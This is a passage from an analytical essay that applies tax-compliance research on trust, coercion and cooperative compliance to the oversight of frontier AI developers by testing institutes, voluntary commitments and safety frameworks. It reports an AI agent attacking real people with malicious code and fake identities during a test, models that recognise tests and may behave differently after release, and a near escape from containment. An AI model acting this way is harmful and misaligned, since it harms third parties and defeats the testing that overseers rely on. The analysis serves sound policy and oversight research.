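Experiments support part of this theory. *Authorities' Coercive and Legitimate Power* (Hofmann, Hartl and colleagues, 2017) reports four studies in which coercive power alone reduced automatic trust. When the authority also had legitimate power, coercion no longer reduced this trust, but it still made the relationship seem more hostile. In the study on insurance fraud, coercion also increased enforced compliance, which reduced people's intention to commit fraud.

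### The survey in Austria, Finland and Hungary

Gangl, Hofmann and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of powerful authorities and trustful taxpayers*, tested the same ideas by surveying 700 taxpayers in Finland, Austria and Hungary, where levels of trust in the state differ. In an earlier survey, 42% of Finns had confidence in their parliament, compared with 30% of Austrians and 21% of Hungarians.

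In Finland and Hungary, people who saw the tax authority as more coercive had less automatic trust in it, while in Austria they had somewhat more. The researchers suggest that culture may affect whether people see coercion as a threat or as protection against cheats. In all three countries, legitimate power was associated with more reasoned trust, which in turn was associated with a stronger intention to pay tax correctly.

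Coercive power, automatic trust and the intermediate factors explained only about 4% of the variation in people's intention to comply. There was little variation to explain, since the average intention to pay correctly was above 6 on a seven-point scale in every country.

The survey also can't show whether legitimate power creates trust or whether people who already trust the tax office give it credit for being helpful and fair. The Austrian and Hungarian participants were acquaintances of university staff and students or other university members, while a market research agency recruited the Finns. Some of the differences between countries may therefore reflect who took part.

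### Circular definitions and self-reports

Separating legitimate from coercive power makes the framework more precise, but it risks making some of its claims true by definition. In 2008 Kirchler and colleagues had already placed legitimate power in the high-trust part of the surface and coercive power in the low-trust part. If power counts as legitimate only where people trust the authority, nobody can observe legitimate power without trust.

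In 2015 Gangl and colleagues accepted that legitimate power and reasoned trust are "two sides of the same coin", but still distinguished them because legitimate power is a perception of the authority's influence, while trust is a decision to make oneself vulnerable to it. They also reinterpreted two earlier experiments, arguing that the descriptions of trusted authorities actually described legitimate power. The 44-nation experiment used the same design, so its results could count as evidence for either trust or legitimate power, depending on the version of the theory.

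The questionnaires do not settle the matter. The 44-nation experiment measured power with a statement that the authorities were very effective at suppressing tax crime. *Drivers of tax compliance* (Dimitras, Fourlas and colleagues, 2025) used a very similar statement to measure legitimate power, and measured coercive power by asking whether the tax authorities "primarily aim to punish". Someone who agrees with that has arguably already expressed distrust.

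Dimitras and colleagues surveyed 1,761 owners of very small Greek businesses and found a correlation of 0.73 between trust and willing compliance. Coercive power was the best predictor of enforced compliance. Both findings fit the framework, but all the answers came from the same questionnaire, and an owner who calls the tax office trustworthy is also likely to give a public-spirited reason for paying. Only 4.1% of invited owners gave complete answers, and they may not have been typical. Once the researchers took trust into account, legitimate power was no longer associated with greater willing compliance, which strengthens the suspicion that trust and legitimate power overlap.

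The evidence from large organisations fits the framework less well. For *Corporate tax compliance*, Siglé, Goslinga and colleagues (2018) surveyed 271 of them in the Netherlands. Those that trusted the tax authority more reported higher levels of willing compliance, as the framework predicts. But those that saw it as more powerful did not report higher levels of enforced compliance, and they reported lower levels of willing compliance. In a summary on the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy, the researchers suggest that managers may benefit from avoiding tax while the owners bear the cost of getting caught. These were again self-reports, from senior tax staff describing their employers.

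None of these studies measured how much tax people paid, and payment records alone would not show why they paid. The Minnesota and Australian letter experiments measured what taxpayers reported or filed, but neither tested all four combinations of trust and power.

The framework can also explain almost any result after the fact. Researchers can attribute a rise in compliance after stricter audits to greater power and a fall to lost trust. To test the framework fairly, they would need to measure trust and power before the audits change and predict which effect will be larger.

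### Demanding test results after a near miss

Suppose a developer's staff stop an AI agent just before it escapes its test environment and reaches outside systems. The regulator hears about the near miss and demands the model's internal test results.

The developer has a file of failed containment tests, which the demand clearly covers. It also has notes on a similar failure in an earlier model. The demand does not cover these notes, and the regulator is unlikely to discover them. The framework's predictions about the file and the notes depend on how the developer sees the regulator.

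When the regulator is **weak and distrusted**, the developer does as little as possible. Its lawyers dispute the regulator's right to the results, it sends the file late and incomplete, and nobody mentions the notes. Prompt and full disclosure would count against the framework unless something else explained it, such as a major customer demanding the same documents.

**Trusted but weak.** The developer hands over both the file and the notes, even though the regulator could do little about a refusal. Its managers believe the regulator will use the information to prevent accidents. If they withheld the notes and a whistleblower later revealed them, that would be evidence against the framework. A single case would not be strong evidence, because the managers may have exaggerated their trust or a lawyer may have overruled them. The same result at several developers would be much stronger evidence.

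**Powerful but distrusted.** The developer submits the file on time but keeps the notes, because fear gives it no reason to reveal something the regulator is unlikely to find. It would count against the framework if the developer volunteered the notes anyway, or if it withheld the file while believing that the regulator would find out and impose a penalty larger than any benefit from secrecy. Obedience alone would be weaker evidence because it can have more than one motive. Anthropic's compliance with the June 2026 export-control directive, for example, fits either fear or acceptance of the government's authority.

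A trusted and powerful regulator receives both the file and the notes. Trust may not affect whether the developer hands over the file, because the regulator could force it to anyway, but trust should affect whether the developer shares the notes. If developers volunteered no more to a powerful regulator they trusted than to one they distrusted, trust would add nothing to enforcement.

The distinction between coercive and legitimate power implies that how a regulator makes a demand affects how open the developer is later. A demand that contains only a deadline and the maximum fine may produce the file but make the developer less forthcoming after the next near miss. A demand from engineers who understand the tests and explain why they need the results should reduce openness less, even if it mentions the same fine. If developers were equally open after both kinds of demand, this part of the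 theory would be wrong. The Austrian survey answers are a reason not to assume that threats always reduce trust.

A researcher could test these predictions by asking developers before an incident what they think of the regulator, then comparing what they disclose with what later audits or whistleblowers reveal. There are few frontier developers, so the evidence would build up slowly. The AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 could provide early cases, but the companies' responses will be hard to interpret without a record of how much they trusted or feared the office beforehand.

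## Cooperative supervision of large companies

Since the early 2000s, some tax authorities have offered large companies an arrangement that tax researchers call cooperative compliance. The company tells the authority about its tax risks as they arise. In return, the authority tells the company early how it will treat those risks and spends less time auditing the company afterwards. This is the most serious attempt so far to build the mutual trust that Kirchler and colleagues described, and it is aimed at companies so complicated that an authority struggles to audit them from outside.

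Australia, Ireland, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States developed the idea independently, and over 20 jurisdictions have since adopted some form of it, according to IBFD's *Cooperative Compliance* (2021). In 2013 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, set out a common version, which it summed up as "transparency in exchange for certainty".

Suppose a manufacturer sells a patent to its own foreign subsidiary. The lower the price, the less tax it pays at home, and nobody can look up the right price because no one else has bought the patent. Under ordinary supervision, the company picks a price, files its return and may learn only years later whether the auditors accept the price. Under cooperative compliance, it shows the tax authority its valuation before filing, and the two sides try to agree on it. The company no longer has to worry about a surprise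 bill, and the authority learns of a deal it might have missed.

Companies value that certainty. *Check Your Attitude* (Judd, McGuire and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 KPMG survey in which 89% of tax directors said that tax disputes had become more challenging over the previous three years.

### Joining and leaving a scheme

The US scheme, the Compliance Assurance Process (CAP), began in 2005 and runs in yearly cycles. The IRS's *Compliance Assurance Process (CAP) eligibility and suitability criteria* require a company to have at least $10 million in assets and to be free of any investigation or lawsuit that would limit the IRS's access to its current tax records.

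Applicants send the IRS a list of the tax issues they expect, along with details of large transactions between their subsidiaries and of their activities abroad. They also fill in a questionnaire about their tax control framework, meaning the procedures a company uses to make sure its tax return is right. For example, a company might require its tax department to review any deal above a certain size before anyone signs it.

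A senior IRS official assesses each application, and the IRS explains any rejection in writing. An accepted company signs a memorandum of understanding and works through its tax issues with the IRS before filing its return. The audit after filing is shorter because the two sides have already settled most of what it would cover.

To stay in the program, a company must normally have no more than one filed return and one unfiled return still open, so it can lose its place by letting disputes drag on. The IRS can also remove a company that breaks the memorandum. In both cases the company goes back to ordinary audits. The IRS's *Highlights and updates for the CAP 2027 application period* announces no substantive changes to these requirements.

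The Dutch scheme, called horizontal monitoring, also began in 2005, with a pilot of about twenty very large businesses. The name contrasts it with traditional "vertical" supervision, in which an inspector checks up on a taxpayer. The tax administration signs an agreement with each company about how both will behave and how closely it will supervise the company. Either side can end the agreement.

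The Dutch tax administration relies heavily on checks that others have already made, starting with the company's own controls, then its internal auditors, then its outside accountants. It adjusts its own work to how good those checks are. A government-appointed committee called the result "justifiable trust", because the authority has evidence for trusting the company. The OECD's *Co-operative Compliance* likewise describes the tax control framework as an objective basis for trust.

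### The Dutch review of 2012

That committee had five members, one of whom also worked for the tax administration. For its report, *Tax supervision* (Stevens, Pheijffer and colleagues, 2012), the committee held discussions with companies and tax advisers, interviewed other Dutch regulators and surveyed more than 3,500 tax officials, over 60% of whom replied.

The committee supported horizontal monitoring for very large businesses, which already have to meet strict rules on corporate governance, but it was much less happy with how the Dutch Tax and Customs Administration had run the scheme. According to the administration's summary of the report, the scheme had started without a business case, a baseline measurement or any indicators of success. Seven years later, nobody could tell whether it had improved compliance or raised any tax. The committee said the administration had relied on intuition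 for too long.

It also found that the administration had expanded the scheme too fast. Medium-sized companies' internal controls did not give enough assurance, and the administration could not show that costs had fallen for them or for itself. Some staff feared that budget cuts would cancel out the time the scheme saved and leave fewer people to audit dishonest taxpayers. Fraud could then rise even if every company in the scheme followed the rules.

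Later Dutch research is inconclusive. *The Effects of Cooperative Compliance on Firms’ Tax Risk, Tax Risk Management* (Eberhartinger and Zieser, 2021) reviews an official evaluation that used surveys and found a positive association between membership and compliance. It also cites Siglé, who combined surveys with compliance statistics and found little evidence that better control frameworks led to better compliance.

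### Better companies or a better scheme

If members pay their tax more accurately than other companies, it is hard to tell whether the scheme is the cause, because companies choose whether to apply and the authority chooses whom to admit. Suppose a country has 100 large companies. Twenty are careful and underpay their tax by 1%, while the other 80 underpay by 5%. If only the careful ones join, members will underpay by a fifth as much as non-members, even though the scheme has changed nothing. If the authority took this as proof of success, admitted the other 80 and cut their audits, it could lose a lot of tax revenue.

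Beck and Lisowsky (2014), in *Tax Uncertainty and Voluntary Real-Time Tax Audits*, found that American companies that reported moderate tax reserves in their accounts were more likely to join CAP than those that reported small or large ones. These reserves cover tax that a company may have to pay if the IRS rejects its position. A plausible reason is that a company with small reserves has little uncertainty to resolve, while one with large reserves may not want the IRS to look closely.

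After adjusting for who joined, Beck and Lisowsky found that members cut their reserves by about 16.5% relative to non-members. Most of the reduction came from companies with moderate reserves. Members may have become less aggressive about tax, or the IRS may have accepted their positions sooner, so that they needed smaller reserves but paid the same tax as before.

Eberhartinger and Zieser compared members and non-members of an Austrian pilot modelled partly on the Dutch scheme. Applicants needed a record of compliance and a tax control framework, or a willingness to develop one. The tax authority turned away financial institutions and the country's largest production groups because they were too complex, so some of the companies hardest to supervise were left out. Each new member went through a final audit and then met tax officials every three to six months.

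Nine of the 13 members completed the survey, as did 31 other large companies. Their tax managers rated changes on a scale from −3 (a strong decrease) to +3 (a strong increase). Members rated changes since they joined, and the others rated changes over the past five or ten years.

| Average reported change | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty about tax | +2.22 | −0.39 |
| Tax risk | −0.78 | +1.19 |
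| Cost of complying | +0.22 | +1.29 |
| Quality of tax risk management | +1.22 | +1.13 |

Members clearly felt more certain than non-members. Their costs also seemed to rise less, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the different periods. Members rated their current risk management higher than non-members rated theirs (5.48 against 4.25 out of 7), but both groups reported almost the same improvement. This is most likely because members already had better systems when they joined.

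Members did not report a significantly larger rise in compliance, and their effective tax rates showed no trend during the pilot. There were only nine members, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, companies seem to get what they want from these schemes, while there is only weak evidence that governments do.

Even the companies may not benefit. German companies with formal tax control systems told Schulz and Sureth-Sloane (2025) that the systems had no effect on the length or scope of their audits or on how often disputes arose, though tax advisers noticed a slight improvement. Schipp (2024) cites research by Larsen on a cooperative project that created mistrust and failed.

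An authority could get a much better answer by holding a lottery. If 60 companies qualified for 30 places, it could admit half at random and audit all 60 equally thoroughly a few years later. None of the evaluations above did this.

### When officials get too close

An inspector who meets the same tax director every quarter for years may start to see problems from the company's side. The inspector depends on the company's openness and may worry that a decision against the company will end it. If the inspector's employer has promoted the scheme as a success, expelling a company is also embarrassing. Economists call this regulatory capture, and it can happen without a bribe or the promise of a job.

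The Dutch committee noticed a version of this problem, in which a company may not know whether a tax inspector is deciding how much it owes or acting as its partner in an agreement. The committee recommended making the role clear each time. It also warned that the tax administration was losing specialist knowledge. Officials who have stopped doing difficult audits may be easier to mislead.

One safeguard is to separate the people who deal with a company from those who approve its settlements. In 2011 a British parliamentary committee criticised the tax authority, HMRC, over a settlement that had let Goldman Sachs off interest on unpaid tax. By the time a court found the settlement lawful, HMRC had appointed a commissioner with no role in handling companies' tax affairs to oversee large settlements. Random audits of members also help, since an inspector who is friendly with a company cannot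 decide whether it is audited. The Dutch committee wanted random checks for small businesses, which join through their accountants or tax advisers.

### The British and American testing institutes

The closest counterpart in AI is the access developers give to two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing unit. Both test models under voluntary agreements, and neither can approve or ban a release.

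AISI began in 2023 and studied more than 30 advanced AI systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It often gets access to models before the public does. In April 2026, for example, AISI reported on pre-release versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, which it had tested for a tendency to sabotage safety research.

Companies sometimes give government researchers much more than the model. As Ticong reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026), Anthropic said in 2025 that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, versions that customers could not use, and internal security information. Anthropic changed some of its defences because of what the researchers found.

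Some developers give evaluators more access than others. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) compared four models. UK AISI had the full written reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5. Because reasoning can show why a model did something, UK AISI could examine Anthropic's models more closely than OpenAI's.

In 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Late that year, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and they still work together.

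AISI publishes some of its results under its own name. CAISI has less freedom to publish, as the White House showed when it told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. A developer can also publish its own account of the same tests.

Under cooperative compliance, Dutch tax officials look mainly at the company and its controls, whereas AISI and CAISI look mainly at the product. A model can do well in a government test even if its developer skipped half the tests in its own safety framework. AISI has started to examine companies' controls too. In July 2026, it described its attempts to find weaknesses in the systems that AI companies use to monitor models internally, which is much closer to inspecting a tax control framework.

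Developers also have less to lose by withdrawing, because AISI can offer them expert testing and perhaps some goodwill, but not fewer inspections or a binding answer about what the law requires.

### What access revealed about Claude Mythos 5

In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations. It had reviewed 122 runs and found 19 such actions in ten of them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). In one run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to press the person in charge to accept it. That person refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

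AISI accepted part of the blame. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. It notified GitHub, where the code appeared, contacted others affected and planned an outside review by METR. A tester that asks companies for their most dangerous models has to show that it can contain them, just as a tax office has to keep companies' trade secrets confidential.

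In October, AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations. AISI replayed the scenario to find out why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less common, even though the model often said such an attack would be harmful when asked separately. A developer that tested its model only by asking it questions could therefore have been wrongly reassured.

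XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both investigations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but differed on why newer models did better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised that they were being tested. AISI found that they said so more often. If Anthropic had investigated alone, outsiders would probably not have known that the reason for the improvement was disputed.

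If the second explanation is right, good test results are weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use. AISI was studying this problem before the incident, and Souly and colleagues had examined whether models could tell a test from real use. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deception, warns that a model able to recognise tests might behave well in them and differently after release. Similarly, a shopkeeper who knows which weeks a tax auditor will examine could record every sale in those weeks and leave some out in others. More access would not fix this by itself, but testers who can read a model's reasoning can at least see when it mentions the possibility of a test.

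### Refused and delayed access

In September 2026 Anthropic did not let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time the company had excluded the institute from such tests. Officials were worried, but the British government said only that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic. The government had no legal power to demand access to the model and imposed no penalty.

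The timing was unfortunate because Anthropic was reporting a large improvement. In its own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. AISI was unusually well placed to check that result because it had discovered the problem. It could still test the model later, but only after Anthropic had released it with whatever safeguards it had.

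Anthropic's reasons are unclear. The refusal came five weeks after AISI disclosed the incident, and if the company was punishing the institute for bad publicity, other testers would learn to keep quiet. The refusal may have a more innocent explanation, since Anthropic had paused some outside cybersecurity tests after the incident and was offering Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations. But Ticong points out that AISI had been able to test Mythos 5 even though that model was also restricted to American organisations after a government review.

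The US government may also have played a part. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American officials had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a senior official who said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". If so, it may have applied to Mythos 5.1, but neither the company nor the government has confirmed this. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the stated purpose was to make sure American systems were secure before other countries received the models.

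The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that the White House had reversed the request by 11 October. American developers could then give AISI early access again, though they were not required to. A British tester can therefore lose access because of a decision in Washington, even if it has a good relationship with the developer.

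AISI still seems willing to criticize companies. It published a critical report on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, while the White House's request was still in force, and its investigation of Mythos 5 less than a month later. But a body that needs a company's permission to test its next model will always have some reason to be gentle, and the public cannot see when it decides not to write a report.

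Tax authorities are in a stronger position than Britain's AISI because companies that don't cooperate still face compulsory supervision. Large Austrian companies that stayed out of the pilot could expect an audit of almost every year's accounts, and a company that leaves CAP or horizontal monitoring returns to ordinary supervision. A developer that refuses testing by AISI faces no compulsory British test in its place. The EU's AI Office, however, can talk to providers informally and still demand information if they stop cooperating.

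The selection problem is also worse with AI, because a developer can choose which models to submit. If it submits the ones it is confident about and withholds the ones that worry it, the published results will make its models look better than they are. AISI and CAISI could make this easier to spot without any new legal power by publishing a list of major releases that shows which models they received, when, and with what access. The public learned that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 only because unnamed people told the Financial Times.

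## Voluntary commitments: which are kept and which erode

Britain's AISI can test a model before release only if the developer agrees, and much else that frontier developers do for safety is also voluntary. Since 2023 they have made two sets of promises to governments, and their safety frameworks contain many more. Enough time has passed to compare these promises with what the companies did.

### The White House commitments of 2023

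In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies agreed to:

- red-team their models, meaning that staff and outsiders attack them to find dangerous abilities
- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect the weights of unreleased models from theft
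- reward outsiders who report flaws
- develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images
- publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and how they did in safety tests
- research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- support AI that helps with problems such as disease and climate change

The companies said they would follow the list until regulation covered the same issues. Nobody had the job of checking whether they did, and there was no penalty for failing.

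The commitments were also loosely worded. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out that the companies had promised to red-team their models without explaining how the results would affect a release. A company could discover an alarming ability, release the model anyway and still have kept its promise. The July text covered only models more powerful than the best ones then available, so a company slightly behind the leaders could argue that its next model didn't count. The September version closed this loophole by comparing each company's new model with its own previous best.

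The most thorough check came two years later, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The paper turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 76.7% and Microsoft at 73.3%. Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%, and the average was a little over 50%.

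Companies did well where they had a commercial reason to. All 16 described their models' capabilities, which also advertises the models. They did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 scoring zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but its company scores fit the 17% in its abstract.) The highest average was 92.2%, for marking AI-generated content, but half of the companies made no sound or image models and so had little to mark.

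These scores measure what companies disclosed. A company earned a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised, so one with excellent but undisclosed protection against theft by employees scored the same as one with no protection. Secrecy is easier to justify for security than for most things, because a detailed description could help a thief. Some of the 11 companies with a zero also hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, was a promise to publish anything.

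Secrecy can't explain all of the silence, though. At least one company passed each of the three indicators on weight security, so companies can publish something useful without giving the details away. The scoring was also sometimes generous. Wang and colleagues credited Meta with protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents child exploitation from being detected.

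The study can't show whether the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. The seven companies that signed in July averaged 69%, against 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the list better.

### The Seoul commitments and their deadline

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies each agreed to publish a safety framework with the thresholds at which they would consider a risk intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. According to the law firm Freshfields, the details were due before the next summit, which opened in France on 10 February 2025.

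Most of the companies published something on time or nearly so. In March, METR (2025) compiled a list of twelve frameworks, ten from the original sixteen companies and two from later signatories, Magic and NVIDIA. xAI had published only a draft, which promised a revised version within three months, but the revision took about six.

Most of the companies that missed the deadline did not publish a framework afterwards. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed the same twelve companies. Six signatories had no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had written one about AI that runs on its devices. The deadline seems to have worked on companies that were close to publishing anyway, and the rest faced little pressure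 once it had passed.

Publishing a document was also easier than keeping the rest of the promise. In February 2025 The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of the sixteen companies had not fully kept it, including Meta and xAI, which had both published something. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The group found the risk thresholds vague even at OpenAI and Microsoft. The grades are campaigners' judgements, but anyone can check whether a framework exists and contains a threshold.

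By July 2026, the main complaint had shifted from missing frameworks to weakened pledges. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework, but its reviewers were more troubled by the top-ranked companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous.

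Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for drastic action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let anyone download their models, even though their customers can add the safety controls they need. That may be a fair objection to Mistral's grade, but it doesn't explain why the company signed a promise to publish a framework and then didn't publish one.

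### Three disputed promises

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report. It published a short one about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. It explained the delay by saying the March version was experimental. In an open letter that August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models went through rigorous safety checks.

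Google promised the White House it would publish reports for "all new significant model public releases". The public could use Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, and Google presented it as its best model, so the label "experimental" is a weak excuse for not publishing a report then. But neither the White House text nor the Seoul text set a deadline. Google kept its promise, but only after the report would have been most useful. A requirement to publish on the day of release would have settled whether the report was late.

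The dispute about Meta concerns a test that the White House list explicitly mentioned, which is whether a model can copy itself. A year later, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told Transformer, for its article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to do this. Meta replied that it did not test for self-replication specifically but did test whether its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which could be a precursor. Because Meta acknowledged skipping the named test, this is the clearest breach of the three cases. Such gaps were common, since Wang and colleagues found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every risk on the list.

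OpenAI's case shows that a vague promise to test models places few limits on how a company tests them. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI squeezed its internal tests of GPT-4o into one week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI told the Post that the launch had been stressful for staff but that it had not cut corners. The company had still kept its promise to test its models, because nobody had specified how long a proper test takes.

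Stein-Perlman's other example was programmes that reward outsiders for finding flaws. Google, Microsoft and Meta had programmes that technically met the commitment but excluded jailbreaks, which are among the flaws that matter most.

### How the frameworks changed

These disputes were over promises whose wording had not changed, but companies can also rewrite their promises. Since 2024, several have added clauses that make their safeguards depend on what competitors do.

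| Framework | What the company would do | How a competitor's conduct could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Pause training if safeguards fell behind capabilities | Loosen restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as reckless development by a clearly bad actor |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Have the required safeguards in place before passing a threshold | Lower them if another developer passed the threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
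| OpenAI, 2025 | Have safeguards in place before releasing a high-risk model | Adjust requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Keep its existing safeguards | Add the strongest ones, delaying if necessary, only with a clear lead or if all relevant competitors had them |

OpenAI said that before using its clause, it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Even so, the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared (Fortune, 2025).

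If that last condition requires safeguards to stay more protective than the competitor's, it limits the damage. Suppose two developers both have this clause and both keep their safeguards at level 8 out of 10. Neither can use the clause to lower its safeguards first, because the other is still at 8. But if a third company releases a similar model with safeguards at level 3, both can drop to just above 3. The least careful company at the frontier then sets the standard for everyone, including companies that would have preferred to stay at 8.

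Anthropic's 2026 version favours weaker safeguards when the company doesn't know what its competitors are doing. Under the 2024 text, strong safeguards were the default, and the company needed a reason to lower them. Now it has to match its relevant competitors only if it has "strong evidence" that all of them can make a convincing safety case. That evidence is hard to get. Most of the companies that Wang and colleagues scored had published nothing that counted towards a score on weight security.

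Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic had also found that its thresholds were too ambiguous to settle arguments. Its models passed the quick tests for biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic also cited a report by the research organisation RAND that called the strongest security the company had considered "currently not possible".

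GovAI at first disliked Anthropic's new policy but came to favor most of it. Its researchers had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise the company wouldn't keep. The old rule also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. In place of the pause commitment, Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and a list of safety goals, though it mostly evaluates its own work.

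The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. GovAI accepts part of this criticism, because people had believed that the pause commitment was binding and Anthropic had not corrected them. Anyone who relied on the 2023 promise without reading the escape clause in a footnote had reason to feel misled.

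Some promises survived all these revisions. Anthropic's third level of safeguards, ASL-3, protects mainly against people with basic scientific training who want to make chemical or biological weapons. The company described these safeguards in detail before it needed them, switched them on in May 2025 and promised in 2026 to maintain or improve them whatever its competitors do. Anthropic considered the cost reasonable, and some competitors had introduced similar filters. It had left the safeguards it later dropped as firm commitments largely undefined, and they would have cost far more.

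OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules again in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that this followed the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's finding that its next model, Astra, might have reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks. Rewriting a rule just as a model is about to trigger it looks bad, but some of the changes that followed made the rules stricter. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes new reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

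### The pauses of 2026

Two companies did stop work that autumn. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Training resumed without a live internet connection, and by then OpenAI had a central system that could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had forced the decision. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for its own capabilities research.

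These decisions are the best evidence that frontier developers will accept a real cost for safety when no law requires it. Eleven days without frontier training is expensive for a company that rents or owns so much computing power, and a model delayed by six weeks earns nothing in that time. The decisions also took effect while competitors carried on.

The effect on safety is harder to see. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the 42-day delay. Anthropic's smaller experiments and every other developer's work continue during the six weeks, so the field as a whole would be delayed by much less than that. The estimate doesn't measure what Anthropic gains by improving its security before the training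 run, which was the stated reason for the delay.

It is also hard to call either pause a kept promise. Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment nine months earlier and since April had said only that it might consider pausing in cases its policy did not cover. OpenAI's framework already required safeguards while a model at the critical threshold was being developed, which fits what it did in September, but the company was reacting to an incident that had just happened. A company can make a costly decision when it sees the need and still refuse to bind itself in advance. This matters to a regulator, which can't plan around a pause that the company is free not to take.

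### Conditional cooperation

Anthropic's reasoning about its competitors resembles a pattern found among taxpayers, many of whom are conditional cooperators who do their share if they think others are doing theirs. Frey and Torgler (2007), in *Tax Morale and Conditional Cooperation*, found in European surveys that people who thought tax evasion was common were less likely to see it as wrong. This is only a correlation, and people who cheat may justify it by telling themselves that everybody does. In the Minnesota experiment, though, a letter correcting the belief that many people cheat had a modest positive effect.

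Laboratory games show the pattern more directly. In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) asked 44 students how much they would pay into a common pot for each average amount that others might pay. About half gave more when others gave more, and just under a third gave nothing regardless of what others gave. The conditional cooperators tended to give slightly less than the others' average. If a group behaves this way over repeated rounds, contributions shrink even though most members want to cooperate.

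Two developers face a similar choice about an expensive safeguard. The numbers below are invented and combine profit with the value each company places on safety.

| | B keeps the safeguard | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the safeguard** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
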